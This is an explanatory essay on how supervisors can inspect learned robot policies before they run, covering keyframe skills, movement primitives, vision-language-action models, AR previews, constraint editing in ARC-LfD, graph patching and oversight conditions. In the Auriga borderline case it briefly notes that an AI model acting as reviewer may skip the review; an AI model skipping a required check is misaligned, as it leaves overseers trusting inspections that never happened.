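# Inspecting a robot's learned policy before it runs

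## What a learned robot policy is and why it is hard to check

A robot policy is the rule a robot uses to turn what it senses into what it does. The input may be a camera image, the angles of the arm's joints or the force on a gripper. The output is a movement, or the motor commands that produce one. A policy for one limited task, such as scooping rice or placing a cup on a shelf, is called a skill. The robot's supervisor is the person who may approve, change or refuse its behaviour. This could be a robotics engineer, but just as easily a nurse or a warehouse worker.

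For most of the history of industrial robotics, engineers wrote policies by hand. To make a robot arm carry a cup of water across a table and pour it into a bowl, a programmer might write these instructions: close the gripper around the cup, rise 20 centimetres, move to a point above the bowl with the wrist level, rotate the wrist by 110 degrees, wait three seconds. Anyone who knows the programming language can find the line that keeps the wrist level and question whether 110 degrees is right. The program may still fail if someone has moved the bowl, but the assumption about the bowl's position is visible in the code. Most robots at work today are programmed in roughly this way. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around five million and describe most deployed robots as single-purpose machines for repetitive jobs.

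Writing instructions by hand becomes laborious when the cups, tables and bowls keep changing. The main alternative is learning from demonstration, in which a person performs the task or guides the robot through it, and an algorithm derives a policy from the recordings. *ARC-LfD* (Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, 2021), a paper on teaching and repairing robot skills, lists the usual methods. The teacher can move the arm by hand, steer it by remote control, or do the task themselves while sensors track their motion. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that moving the arm by hand generally gives better skills than remote control, and that users prefer it. It also found that people without robotics training sometimes lead the arm close to a singularity, a posture in which it loses the ability to move in some direction. The teacher has no way of seeing this mistake, and the resulting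 skill performs poorly.

### Three ways to store what the robot learned

How much a person can read off a learned policy depends a great deal on the form in which the robot keeps it.

The simplest form is a sequence of waypoints. The algorithm lines up several recordings of the same task, groups the points that correspond, and keeps a short series of hand positions and orientations: at the cup, above the table, beside the bowl, tilted over the bowl. Luebbers and colleagues call such points keyframes and let users attach explicit conditions to them. When the robot executes the skill, a separate motion planner plans the route from each waypoint to the next. Each waypoint is a place in the room and an angle of the hand, so a supervisor can read it and see, for example, that it lies too close to a lamp. But the waypoints don't show the route between them, which the planner generates anew each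 time. If nothing forbids the planner to roll the wrist on the way, the hand can spill the water between two waypoints even though it is upright at both.

A second form is an equation of movement fitted to a demonstration. The best-known version is the dynamic movement primitive, which Auke Ijspeert, Jun Nakanishi and Stefan Schaal developed in the early 2000s. It treats the hand as if a damped spring were pulling it towards a goal, and adds a learned push that bends the path into the demonstrated shape. For one coordinate x of the hand, say its height, a common early formulation is:

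τ dv/dt = K(g − x) − Dv + (g − x₀) f(s), with τ dx/dt = v

Here g is the goal, x₀ the starting point, v the speed (scaled by τ), K the stiffness of the spring, D the damping, and τ a constant that stretches or compresses the movement in time. The learned part is f, a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions. Its argument s acts as a clock, starting at 1 and decaying towards 0. To learn the skill, the algorithm takes position, speed and acceleration from the recording, solves the equation for f at each moment, and fits the weights to the result. Because f fades out as s decays, the spring eventually dominates and the hand settles at the goal whatever the weights are.

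A person can read from a movement primitive where the motion will end, how long it will take, and that it will come to rest. The weights are harder to interpret. They encode the shape of the path, but few people could look at thirty of them and picture the curve, and a small change to the goal can have startling effects. In the formulation above, the whole path scales with the distance from start to goal. Suppose the demonstration began with the hand 10 centimetres above the table, rose to 30 and ended at 11. The net change in height is one centimetre and the arc rises 20. If the bowl is then put on a mat, so that the goal becomes 12 centimetres, the arc doubles to 40. If the goal is lowered to 9 centimetres, the sign flips and the hand goes 20 centimetres below its starting point, into the table. Nobody would have found this by looking at the weights. Later formulations changed the scaling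 to avoid this particular fault.

The tilt of the wrist has its own equation, driven by the same clock. In the basic version, the clock follows elapsed time regardless of where the hand is. If something holds the arm back for a second during a pouring task, the wrist still starts to tip on schedule, before the cup reaches the bowl. Designers can add a term that slows the clock when the arm lags, and a supervisor would need to know whether they had.

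The third form, which is behind most of the recent excitement, is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. It is a large neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs robot actions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version as converting vision and language input into motor control. In a typical design, the network receives the current picture and an instruction such as "pour the water into the bowl", computes commands for the next moment or so of movement, and repeats this with a new picture until the task ends. Training stores what the network learns in its weights, often billions of numbers adjusted little by little. The model uses the same weights for pouring, folding shirts and everything else it can do, so there is no separate pouring skill to inspect.

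A supervisor can read the instruction and see the images going in and the commands coming out. Some VLAs also produce a line of reasoning in words, though how closely this text matches the robot's actions is an open question. In practice, people can't read the weights as they would read a program, though researchers can run experiments on them, for instance by altering part of the network and watching how the output changes. A VLA also has no stored path to inspect. With waypoints or a movement primitive, someone can draw the intended motion in advance, at least roughly. A VLA generates its motion step by step as images arrive, so the only way to see a path is to run the model on real, simulated or predicted images.

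These models are also easy to modify. Parada reports that a smaller version, built to run on the robot itself, adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. This is convenient for the owner, but it also means that a robot's policy may have changed since someone examined it a week earlier.

### What demonstrations leave open

Even a perfectly legible record of the demonstrations would not show which of their regularities matter to the teacher. A teacher takes the robot's arm and carries a full cup to the bowl three times, while the robot records the position and angle of its hand. In all three recordings, the cup stays upright until it is over the bowl. The hand also passes to the left of the kettle, stays at least 15 centimetres above the table and takes about six seconds. The teacher cares intensely about keeping the cup upright and hardly at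 all about the rest, but the recorded data doesn't include that difference. Luebbers and colleagues use the same example and say that data on the robot's own state will not adequately capture the concept of "keeping a cup upright".

If ten features stayed the same across every demonstration, each may or may not be a requirement, so 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets of requirements fit the recordings equally well. A careful teacher can shrink this number by varying features that aren't required. Passing to the right of the kettle in one demonstration shows that passing on the left was optional, and doing the same for six of the ten features leaves 16 sets. But the teacher cannot establish that a feature *is* required using successful demonstrations alone. The cup is upright in every good demonstration, but even a hundred of them would be consistent with the teacher merely happening to hold it that way.

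This does no harm as long as the robot stays close to the demonstrations, because copying them keeps the cup upright. But when a new obstacle forces the arm onto another route, the algorithm has to give up some regularity of the demonstrations. If it treats height above the table and tilt of the wrist as equally free to change, it may well change the tilt and tip the cup.

A VLA has an advantage here because it has trained on much more than the three demonstrations, and people in that other material mostly carry cups upright. The instruction also helps. I don't expect either to be enough, because "pour the water" doesn't specify how much spilling is acceptable, and the answer varies from job to job. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had to set its own limits when it designed household tasks for simulated robots. In its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), pouring water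 through a coffee dripper counts as a success only if at least 150 millilitres go through and no more than 5% ends up elsewhere. For watering plants, the allowance is 20%.

### Robot learning in late 2026

Learned policies have improved quickly this year. On 10 November, Google DeepMind released a new VLA, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable. The company tried it on more than 200 real tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives some of the results. Success at taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table rose from 29% with the earlier model to 75%, and success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers with 96% success. Google DeepMind did not disclose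 how many trials that figure was based on or how long they lasted, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

General-purpose language models have overtaken systems built specifically for robots on some rankings. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, ranks two general-purpose models first and second. It also tracks how many tasks on five benchmarks the best policy can do reliably, which means succeeding in at least four attempts out of five. Within three months, that share grew from 25% to 43%.

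Tests by Artificial Analysis show how uneven the abilities are. Each language model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, with five practice episodes per task and then ten scored ones in new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 scored episodes. It was perfect at playing a toy piano and at fitting parts onto a moving cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry episode ended with a single item in the washing machine. A supervisor who had watched the piano playing would have had little reason to expect the failures with laundry.

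These language models combine written and learned policies. They write code and notes during practice and keep them for later. A supervisor can read those files, but the model's weights determine what it does with them during the run.

### Trying the skill on the real robot

The obvious way to check a learned skill is to run it and watch. This may be enough for a light arm and a plastic cup. It is a worse method when the water is hot or a person sits nearby, because the supervisor then discovers a fault only when it causes an accident. A stop button gives limited protection, since an arm moving at one metre per second travels about 25 centimetres in the quarter of a second a person needs to react. Running the robot slowly is safer, but water that stays in the cup at low speed may slosh out at working speed.

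Physical trials also take time. Someone has to refill the cup, wipe the table and put everything back before each new attempt. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) says that the robotics company XDOF tests policies on 16 tasks with 30 repeats each. Six robot stations working in parallel can run the 480 trials in a day, and people then label the steps, failed grasps and collisions. One station at the same pace would need six days. Even thirty repeats can miss rare failures, since a policy that fails once in a hundred attempts has about a 74% chance of passing all thirty. Rachman and colleagues note that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

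Simulation avoids the spills and the waiting, but Luebbers and colleagues point out that it needs a detailed model of the place where the robot will work, and building one can be a technical project in itself. They add that even a small change in the surroundings or the task may require an entirely new set of demonstrations. In the kitchen with the cup and the bowl, the surroundings change whenever somebody puts away the dishes.

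## What it means to inspect a policy before it runs

To inspect a policy is to examine it, or its expected behaviour, before the physical robot executes it. A person might read a list of saved waypoints, or put on a headset and watch a virtual arm carry a virtual cup across the real table. A display that shows the expected behaviour itself is a preview.

Inspecting a policy before it runs means inspecting it before a particular run. Someone who watches a preview of Tuesday's run has inspected that run. They may also have learned something about Wednesday's, but showing that requires a further argument.

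### What the supervisor can look at

Robots store some of their knowledge in a readable form, and the simplest inspection is to read it. ARC-LfD, a system by Luebbers and colleagues, draws a skill's keyframes and their conditions in the user's view of the workplace. Without watching any motion, a supervisor can see that the condition "keep the cup upright" is missing. The robot's current estimate of where a bowl is can also be read this way, although it comes from sensors rather than training. A VLA stores very little knowledge in a readable form.

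A preview shows the robot's predicted path, its timing, and when the gripper will open or close. *Augmented Reality and Robotics* (Suzuki, Karim and colleagues, 2022) classifies 460 papers and describes several ways of drawing a path, including lines, waypoints and "ghosts", which are rows of half-transparent copies of the robot along its route. A supervisor can see from these drawings that the robot's elbow will hit a lamp, for example, but not why the robot is taking that route.

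Some systems also give their reasons in words. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), from StellarEdge AI, describes software that lets a general-purpose AI model control a simulated two-armed robot. Before the model can move the arms, it must write a plan and a short list of assumptions, such as that the gripper is holding the mug. It labels each assumption as pending, supported, contradicted or unknown. A supervisor could check the list against the scene, but the robot might still move badly even if the list is sensible.

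Showing what the robot cannot do can also help. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) describes graphics that help people judge what a robot can see. A supervisor who learns that the cup is outside the camera's view can expect trouble without seeing a planned path.

All of this can appear on an ordinary screen, on a tablet, in a headset or through a projector. Projectors let several people see the same picture, but as Suzuki and colleagues note, fixed ones only work where someone has installed them. Virtual reality replaces the whole view with computer graphics, while AR leaves the real room visible. Tornberg, Torck and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* that AR is common where the robot is in sight, and virtual reality where it is elsewhere or doesn't exist yet. In their experiment, people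 who steered a robot through several rooms reported less mental demand and frustration with AR than with virtual reality. Steering a robot is different from spotting a fault in advance, so this is at most weak evidence in favour of AR previews.

### Other ways of checking a policy

Interpretability research studies the computation inside a network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies activation patching to the parts of two VLAs that produce actions. This technique copies internal activity from one run of a network into another to see whether the output changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed a VLA's behaviour by altering its internal activity, both in simulation and on a real arm. Experiments like these can show how an instruction influences an action, but a supervisor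 who wants to know whether the arm will hit the lamp still needs to see the arm's path. However, if researchers found a reliable internal sign that a model had mistaken the sugar jar for the bowl, a display could show that sign before the run.

Formal verification tries to prove that a policy satisfies a precisely written requirement. For the cup, the requirement might be:

upright U over_bowl

The U stands for "until" in temporal logic, a notation for requirements that extend over time. The formula is true of a run if the cup reaches the bowl at some point and stays upright until then. A proof would cover every run that the mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings allows, whereas a preview usually covers one. But many current tools only handle fairly small, simple networks. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*,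 report that the tools often can't analyse transformers and diffusion models, the kinds of network behind the best policies. A proof covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. A person watching a preview may notice the arm carrying water over an open laptop even if nobody thought to write a requirement about laptops.

Statistical testing estimates a policy's failure rate by running it many times and counting the failures. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) stresses that conclusions from simulated tests depend heavily on how well the sampled conditions represent the real ones. A related method, falsification, searches for a starting situation in which the policy breaks a requirement. Finding one proves that the policy has a fault, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that it has none. Inspection is narrower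 than either method because it is meant to determine only what the robot is about to do in its current situation, where even a policy that succeeds 99% of the time may be about to hit a lamp.

Robots can also move in ways that make their goals easy to read, but an observer learns the goal this way only once the robot is moving, and inspection happens before that. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) calls a motion predictable if it is what a person who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if its first part lets a person work out the goal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) measures legibility at a given moment as the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal after seeing the motion so far. Suppose there are two bowls and the robot is heading for the left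 one. If it swings wide to the left at the start, the observer may be 90% sure of the goal after half a second, so the legibility at that moment is 0.9. The detour also makes the path less predictable to someone who already knew the goal.

A runtime monitor watches for signs of failure while the robot works. Sentinel, a monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether the policy's successive plans are consistent with one another and uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that is closer to inspection. It estimates the risk of failure both from the current camera image and for the situation that the next proposed movement would lead to. If either estimate crosses its threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, possibly before the dangerous movement begins.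 This is still monitoring, because the run is already under way and the examiner is a program. If the same program showed a supervisor its forecast before the run, it would be part of an inspection.

### Physical context

Whether a motion is acceptable depends on its physical context. Raising the hand to 30 centimetres is fine over an empty table but a mistake under a low shelf. Physical context means the objects, people and distances around the robot, and facts about them that matter for the job, such as that the kettle is hot or that a child usually sits on that chair. Cameras can measure some of this, but only the people who work there know other parts of it.

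*fARfetch* (Fronk, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for directing a robot dog outdoors. The user shapes a path on a miniature map, and a headset shows its waypoints as translucent marks at the corresponding places in the real surroundings. The robot sets off only after the user presses a virtual button on their wrist, so the user has a chance to route it around obstacles that standard navigation software might not avoid.

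A simulation on a screen shows only what somebody has modelled, while augmented reality (AR) overlays a simulated robot on the real workplace. The overlay needs a three-dimensional model of the robot, its planned trajectory, and an alignment between the robot's coordinates and the headset's. In *Augmented Reality interface to verify Robot Learning*, Diehl, Plopski and colleagues (2020) used such an overlay, with a description of the robot's current action, so that people could check a taught task. They list not having to model the entire environment as one of AR's advantages.

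The drawback is that a basic overlay shows the robot but not the effects of its actions. The virtual fingers close around the real cup and the virtual hand moves away, but the cup stays on the table and the water in it doesn't move. This is a serious problem for a VLA, because each action depends on the latest image, and the camera image still shows the cup on the table when it should be in the air. To preview anything after the first grasp, someone has to simulate or predict how the scene changes, at least for the cup and the water.

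Without a model of the kettle's shape, a headset will also draw an arm in front of the kettle where the arm would pass behind it. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* addresses a small version of this problem by adding an invisible copy of the robot's head, which hides any graphics that the real head should cover. Doing the same for every object on a crowded table would require much of the modelling that AR was supposed to avoid.

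### From a motion plan to a picture in the room

*ROS2MR* (Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process of getting a motion plan into a headset. The system starts with a trajectory from ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software, or from its motion planner MoveIt. The trajectory is a table of times and joint angles. A helper program writes it to a file and can combine several plans into one, such as reaching for a cup, carrying it and letting go. The program will not combine two plans if any joint would have to jump by more than 0.0001 radians, or about 0.006 degrees.

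The user uploads the file to a web page and picks the matching robot model. A converter checks that the times increase and that the necessary values are present, then matches the angles to the joints by name, because different programs may list the joints in different orders. If the converter swapped the elbow and the wrist, the preview could look smooth and convincing but be wrong.

The headset application requires 30 frames per second, so an eight-second motion needs 241 frames, including the first and last. The original plan may have far fewer points, in which case the converter has to fill in the angles between them. For example, a joint might be at 0 degrees at the start and at 40 degrees two seconds later. If the file contains only positions, the converter uses a constant speed and puts the joint at 10 degrees after half a second. If the file also specifies that the joint is at rest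 at both ends, the converter fits a smooth curve and puts it at 6.25 degrees.

In a test with only five points over eight seconds, the positions-only method was off by up to 2.4 degrees. Including speeds brought the error below a ten-thousandth of a degree, although Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues point out that the test motion was one the curve can reproduce exactly. For an arm stretched out to 85 centimetres, an error of 2.4 degrees in the base joint would put the drawn hand about 3.6 centimetres out of place.

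The converter treats the gripper separately, as either open or closed. A command to close at 0.51 seconds shows up in the next frame, at 0.533 seconds. If the gripper closed and reopened between two frames, the preview might not show it.

Finally, the headset loads the converted file, the user places a virtual arm in the room, and the motion plays. The tests covered the conversion, but not the timing on the headset, how well the motion matches a physical robot's, or how well people can spot errors. Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues warn against treating the files as equivalent to what a robot's controller would execute.

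Placing the arm by hand suits students who have no robot. A preview of an existing robot has to begin exactly where that robot stands, and this requires alignment. The robot and the headset each measure positions from their own origin, so the same cup has two sets of coordinates. Fronk and colleagues solve this by having both devices look at one printed marker. Each works out where the marker is in its own coordinates, and the system combines the answers:

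T(robot → headset) = T(marker → headset) × T(marker → robot)⁻¹

Each T is a transformation, a rotation plus a shift, that converts positions from one coordinate system to another. If all the axes are parallel, and the marker lies 2 metres to the right of the headset's origin and 0.5 metres to the right of the robot's, then the robot's origin is 1.5 metres to the right of the headset's. The system can now draw any point on the robot's path in the right place.

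Alignment errors grow with distance from the marker. If the headset misjudges the marker's orientation by one degree, a drawing two metres away is off by about 3.5 centimetres, enough to make a collision look like a narrow miss. *ARTHUR* (2025), on an AR tool for planning work shared by people and robots, uses QR codes on fixed surfaces for alignment. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), which uses a walking robot, starts from a shared marker and then keeps correcting the alignment by fitting the robot's laser scans to the headset's map of the room.

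### Three borderline cases

A slow first run on the real robot is a cautious trial rather than an inspection, because the robot is already moving. The supervisor may learn a lot from it about the next run.

A video of yesterday's run is a record of one test, and it can serve as a preview only if the supervisor has good reason to expect the same motion again. If an arm in a fenced cell repeats the same stored motion all day, the video may be an excellent forecast. But a VLA's motion yesterday depended on yesterday's images, when the kettle may have been somewhere else.

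The hardest case is a policy that replans ten times a second. Each plan may reach a second or more into the future, but a new one replaces it after 100 milliseconds, less time than a person needs to react. *SteerUMI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to display such plans. People performed tasks with handheld grippers, without a robot present, while a headset drew several paths that a VLA might take from the current position, since the model can produce different motions from the same image. Going from camera image to predicted action took about 300 milliseconds. That was fast enough for collecting better training examples, but nobody could have approved each plan before the next one arrived.

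A supervisor could instead inspect a forecast of the whole run, made by letting the policy respond to simulated or predicted images, but this shows only one of many possible runs. Another option is to avoid replanning, as Auriga does. It works out a complete sequence of movements, shows it to the AI model in charge, and then replays exactly that sequence. By default, the robot stops if the gripper ends a movement more than 10 millimetres or about 9 degrees from where it was in the preview.

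This makes the preview closely match the commanded motion, but the robot can no longer adjust its path if somebody nudges the cup. In *Auriga Technical Report*, the simulated world also stands still while the model looks at the preview, unlike a real kitchen. The reviewer is an AI model, which may skip the review, so the results don't show that a person would catch the faults.

### The argument for inspection

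The argument for inspection is that people can find a policy's errors while they are still harmless, and so stay in charge of what robots do. This argument depends on four premises.

1. **The display is faithful.** What the supervisor sees corresponds to what will produce the robot's action. This is false if the preview comes from an older version of the policy, leaves out a movement of the gripper, or gives a reason that has no influence on the motion. A faithful plan can also lead to an unexpected result if the display leaves out contact, slipping or sloshing.

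2. **People notice the mismatch.** The supervisor recognises that the displayed behaviour differs from what they want or what the workplace allows. This is false if the fault is too small or too brief to see, if the virtual arm hides it, or if the supervisor has sat through forty good previews and stopped looking carefully. It is also false if they don't know the job well enough to recognise the fault.

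3. **The finding carries over to later runs.** What the supervisor learned from one preview remains true when the robot repeats the task. This is false if someone has moved the kettle or updated the policy, or if the policy picks a different route from the same starting point. Without this premise, the supervisor has to inspect every run.

4. **The supervisor has the power and time to act.** They can refuse, change or postpone the run. This is false if the only button says "start", if every correction has to wait for an engineer, or if the robot begins moving before they have finished looking.

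Inspection can let many faulty runs go ahead even when each stage usually works. If the preview reveals 90% of faults, supervisors notice 80% of those, and they can stop the run in 90% of the cases they notice, inspection prevents about 65% of the faulty runs.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives more general conditions for a person to oversee a system effectively. Two of them, access to the relevant knowledge and the power to affect what happens, overlap with the premises above. The other two are self-control, which means the person must be in a state to act deliberately, and fitting intentions, which means they must want to do the job properly. A supervisor who approves every preview without looking because their shift is about to end would fail the last condition, even if the display were good.

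## Skills stored in a form people can view and edit

ARC-LfD, the system by Luebbers and colleagues that draws keyframes in the user's view of the workplace, lets a supervisor spot a fault in a skill and repair it using the same headset. It builds on Concept Constrained Learning from Demonstration (CC-LfD), which Carl Mueller, Jeff Venicx and Bradley Hayes introduced in *Robust Robot Learning from Demonstration and Skill Repair Using Conceptual Constraints* (2018). CC-LfD stores a skill as a short list of keyframes, each with its own constraints. Each constraint is a yes-or-no test, such as whether the cup is upright, that the computer can apply to any position of the robot.

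### From demonstrations to keyframes

The teacher first guides the arm through the task several times. Two recordings rarely have the same timing. After five seconds, the cup may be above the table in one and already at the bowl in the other. The algorithm lines them up with dynamic time warping, which pairs points by similarity instead of by clock time. In its standard form, the method fills in a grid of costs:

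C(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}

Here d(i, j) is the distance between point i of one recording and point j of the other, and C(i, j) is the lowest total distance for matching everything up to those two points. One point may match several points in the other recording. If the hand's height goes 10, 30, 10 centimetres in one recording and 10, 10, 30, 30, 10 in another because the teacher hesitated, the total distance is zero.

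Next, the algorithm divides the aligned points into consecutive groups, called keyframes, and fits a probability distribution to the hand positions and angles in each. *Augmented Reality Interface for Constrained Learning from Demonstration* (Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version that used Gaussian kernel density estimation. This puts a small bell curve on each recorded point and averages the curves, so the distribution is wider where the teacher's movements varied more. If two neighbouring keyframes are nearly the same, the algorithm deletes one, which also stops the robot from moving back and forth between them. It never deletes a keyframe where the constraints change, such as the point above the bowl where the cup no longer has to stay upright.

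The algorithm applies constraints through rejection sampling. It draws random positions from a keyframe's distribution, throws away those that break a constraint, and fits a new distribution to the rest. If a cup must stay upright but the teacher let it tilt in one demonstration, most samples resembling that demonstration are thrown away, so nobody has to find and delete the bad recording. According to *Robust Robot Learning from Demonstration and Skill Repair Using Conceptual Constraints*, one new demonstration with constraints can be enough to repair a skill.

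To perform the skill, the robot draws one waypoint from each keyframe in order, again accepting only those that satisfy the constraints, and a motion planner connects them. Mueller (2020) acknowledges in *Abstract Constraints for Safe and Robust Robot Learning from Demonstration* that the planner ignores the constraints between waypoints. Keyframes therefore have to be closer together than they otherwise would. Hayes and Heckman (2021), in *Life-long Learning for Motion Planning in Human Populated Environments*, list a new constrained motion planning technique among their results for the year, which could help enforce the constraints between waypoints.

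In CC-LfD, the teacher must state the constraints while moving the arm, and only sees their effect when the robot executes the skill. ARC-LfD lets people add constraints afterwards, so a supervisor can look at a skill somebody taught last year, add a constraint in the headset, and have the algorithm rebuild the keyframes without a new demonstration.

### What the headset shows

The user wears a Microsoft HoloLens, which leaves both hands free and gives the graphics depth by showing each eye a slightly different image. For each keyframe, the headset draws a copy of the robot's gripper at one position picked at random from the distribution. The copies run from green to grey to show their order. A copy turns bright red if it breaks a constraint.

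Red refers only to constraints that somebody has added. A row of green and grey grippers may pass through a vase because the system has no model of the vase, and the user has to notice. The headset also draws only the gripper, so it wouldn't show an elbow about to hit a lamp.

When the user selects a keyframe, its constraints appear as translucent purple shapes. The system has three types that users can edit:

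| Constraint | Condition on the gripper | What the user sets | Shape in the headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | z ≥ h, or z ≤ h | The height h and the direction | A plane with arrows |
| Orientation | Each restricted angle is within α of a reference angle | The reference orientation and the allowed deviation α | A cone and a fan |
| Over-under | (x − a)² + (y − b)² ≤ r² | The location (a, b) and the radius r | A cylinder |

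In these conditions, z is the gripper's height and x and y are its position over the table. An orientation constraint can leave some angles free. For a cup of coffee, the 2019 prototype limits forward and sideways tilt but lets the gripper turn freely about the vertical axis.

Luebbers and colleagues chose these three because they cover many common tasks, and others are possible. None of the three limits speed, so a supervisor cannot use them to make the robot carry hot soup slowly. *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* presents a different method that can limit speed. The user starts with one imperfect demonstration and adds conditions in temporal logic, and training penalises movements that break them. The method needs no keyframes. However, a penalty during training only makes violations less likely, while ARC-LfD's filter rejects every waypoint that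 fails the test.

### Getting past an obstacle

In one of ARC-LfD's tests, the robot had learned to carry an object from the right side of a table to the left. The researchers then stacked foam blocks halfway across the table. A user wearing the headset sees a row of virtual grippers and can tell that the middle ones are too low to clear the blocks.

The user makes a pinching gesture at a menu above the robot to choose a height constraint. A purple plane replaces the grippers, and the user moves it above the foam. They confirm the constraint, apply it to the keyframes around the middle of the table, and press a button to send the change to the robot. The algorithm relearns the keyframes, and the headset displays the new ones. The user can then edit again or approve the skill for execution.

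A skill may be hard to adapt if the teacher was very consistent, because during relearning a constraint can only select from the range of movements that the demonstrations suggest. Suppose the hand's height at the middle keyframe follows a bell curve with an average of 22 centimetres and a standard deviation of 6, and the user puts the plane at 30. About 9% of the samples are above the plane. The algorithm keeps those, and their average height is about 33 centimetres, so the hand now clears the foam. If the teacher had been more consistent, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, only about one sample in 32,000 would be above the plane. Luebbers and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a skill to a changed task requires enough variation in the demonstrations.

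The hand can also hit the foam between waypoints. Suppose the foam is 25 centimetres tall. The last keyframe before it has no height constraint and puts the hand 5 centimetres short of the foam and 12 centimetres above the table. The next keyframe puts the hand 5 centimetres past the foam's near edge, at a height of 32 centimetres. Moving in a straight line between them, the hand reaches the edge at 22 centimetres and hits the foam, but the display would show neither gripper in red. The user could fix this by applying the plane to one more keyframe, but they would have to imagine the path between the grippers to notice the problem.

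Mueller, Tabrez and Hayes, in *Interactive Constrained Learning from Demonstration Using Visual Robot Behavior Counterfactuals*, propose animating the gripper between keyframes and letting users compare versions of a skill side by side, for example with and without a constraint. They also propose marking likely success or failure, for example with a green box around the bowl if a simulated pour lands in it. This would show users something the constraints can't easily express, since whether the water lands in the bowl isn't a property of any single hand position.

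### Three case studies with one user

Luebbers and colleagues tested ARC-LfD on three tasks with a Sawyer robot arm. Each skill began with eight demonstrations in which a person moved the arm by hand. The user was a member of the research team.

In the first task, the robot put a rectangular object into a tight-fitting crate, which was horizontal in one setup and vertical in the other. The user had varied the object's orientation during the demonstrations and added an orientation constraint to the last few keyframes to match each crate. The second task was the one with the foam. In the third, the robot poured the contents of a cup into a bowl, which the researchers moved further back on the table between setups. The user placed the cylinder of an over-under constraint where the pouring should happen. The robot completed all three tasks in both setups, with no new demonstrations in between.

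On average, it took 120 seconds to view a skill, create and apply a constraint, wait for the algorithm to relearn, and view and approve the result. This is quick enough for a busy workplace. The paper doesn't report how long reteaching a skill from scratch would take, so it is unclear how much time the system saves. It also doesn't report how many times the robot attempted each task.

The case studies show that the system works for someone who understands it, but not that other people would find errors with it. The user already knew about the foam and knew that a height constraint would fix the problem. A warehouse worker would have to notice the problem, realise that a constraint could solve it, and choose the right type of constraint and the right keyframes. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Tabrez, Kawell and Hayes treat helping people to specify constraints as a separate research problem.

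The 2019 paper outlines a proposed experiment in which participants would add constraints with no display, with a flat screen and with AR. Mueller and colleagues propose a four-group experiment in which participants would judge whether a skill will succeed after its constraints are changed. The ARC-LfD paper contains neither comparison.

### Patching a graph of actions

Keyframes suit tasks in which the path of the hand matters most, but opening a bottle depends more on performing the right actions in the right order. In *Interactive Robot Knowledge Patching using Augmented Reality*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) stored this skill as an And-Or graph, a branching diagram of the task. An And-node stands for steps the robot must perform one after another, and an Or-node for alternatives, each with a probability. The branches end in basic actions such as "grasp" and "twist". To plan a run,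 the robot starts at the top, follows every branch of each And-node and picks one branch at each Or-node. One possible result is the sequence approach, grasp, twist, ungrasp, move, grasp, twist, pull.

The graph came from 20 recordings of people opening medicine bottles. The sensor tracked their hand movements but not force, so twisting a child-proof cap while pressing down looked the same as just twisting it. As a result, the graph had no action for pressing.

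In the headset, the user can see the graph next to the real robot, follow the choice at each node, and see arrows for the forces on the gripper. When the robot failed to open a child-proof bottle, the arrows showed that it was hardly pressing down. The user dragged a virtual gripper downwards to define a new action, "push", and added it to the graph as an alternative to "twist". The forces for "grasp" and "pinch" were identical because this robot's gripper performs them in the same way, so the user could delete one.

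After these changes, success on three child-proof bottles rose from 30%, 20% and 20% to 90%, 70% and 70%. On a bottle with an ordinary cap, it fell from 90% to 80%. Liu and colleagues don't treat this drop as a real difference. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, but if there were ten per bottle, the drop amounts to one extra failure. The paper also includes no study of how well other people can use the interface.

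This repair came after a failed run, but someone familiar with child-proof caps might have found the fault in advance by reading the graph, because a missing "push" is fairly easy to notice in a list of seven actions. The graph would be less help if it included "push" but the robot pushed too gently. The action would have the same name, and the user would only learn about the weak push from the force arrows during a run.

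### Which explanations helped people predict the robot

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of the bottle-opening robot that could also use touch. People opened bottles 64 times while wearing a glove with 26 force sensors. A neural network learned from this data to predict the next action from the forces on the robot's gripper. The robot combined the network's predictions with an And-Or graph. It tried to open each of five bottles 31 times, and did significantly better with the combination than with the graph or the network alone.

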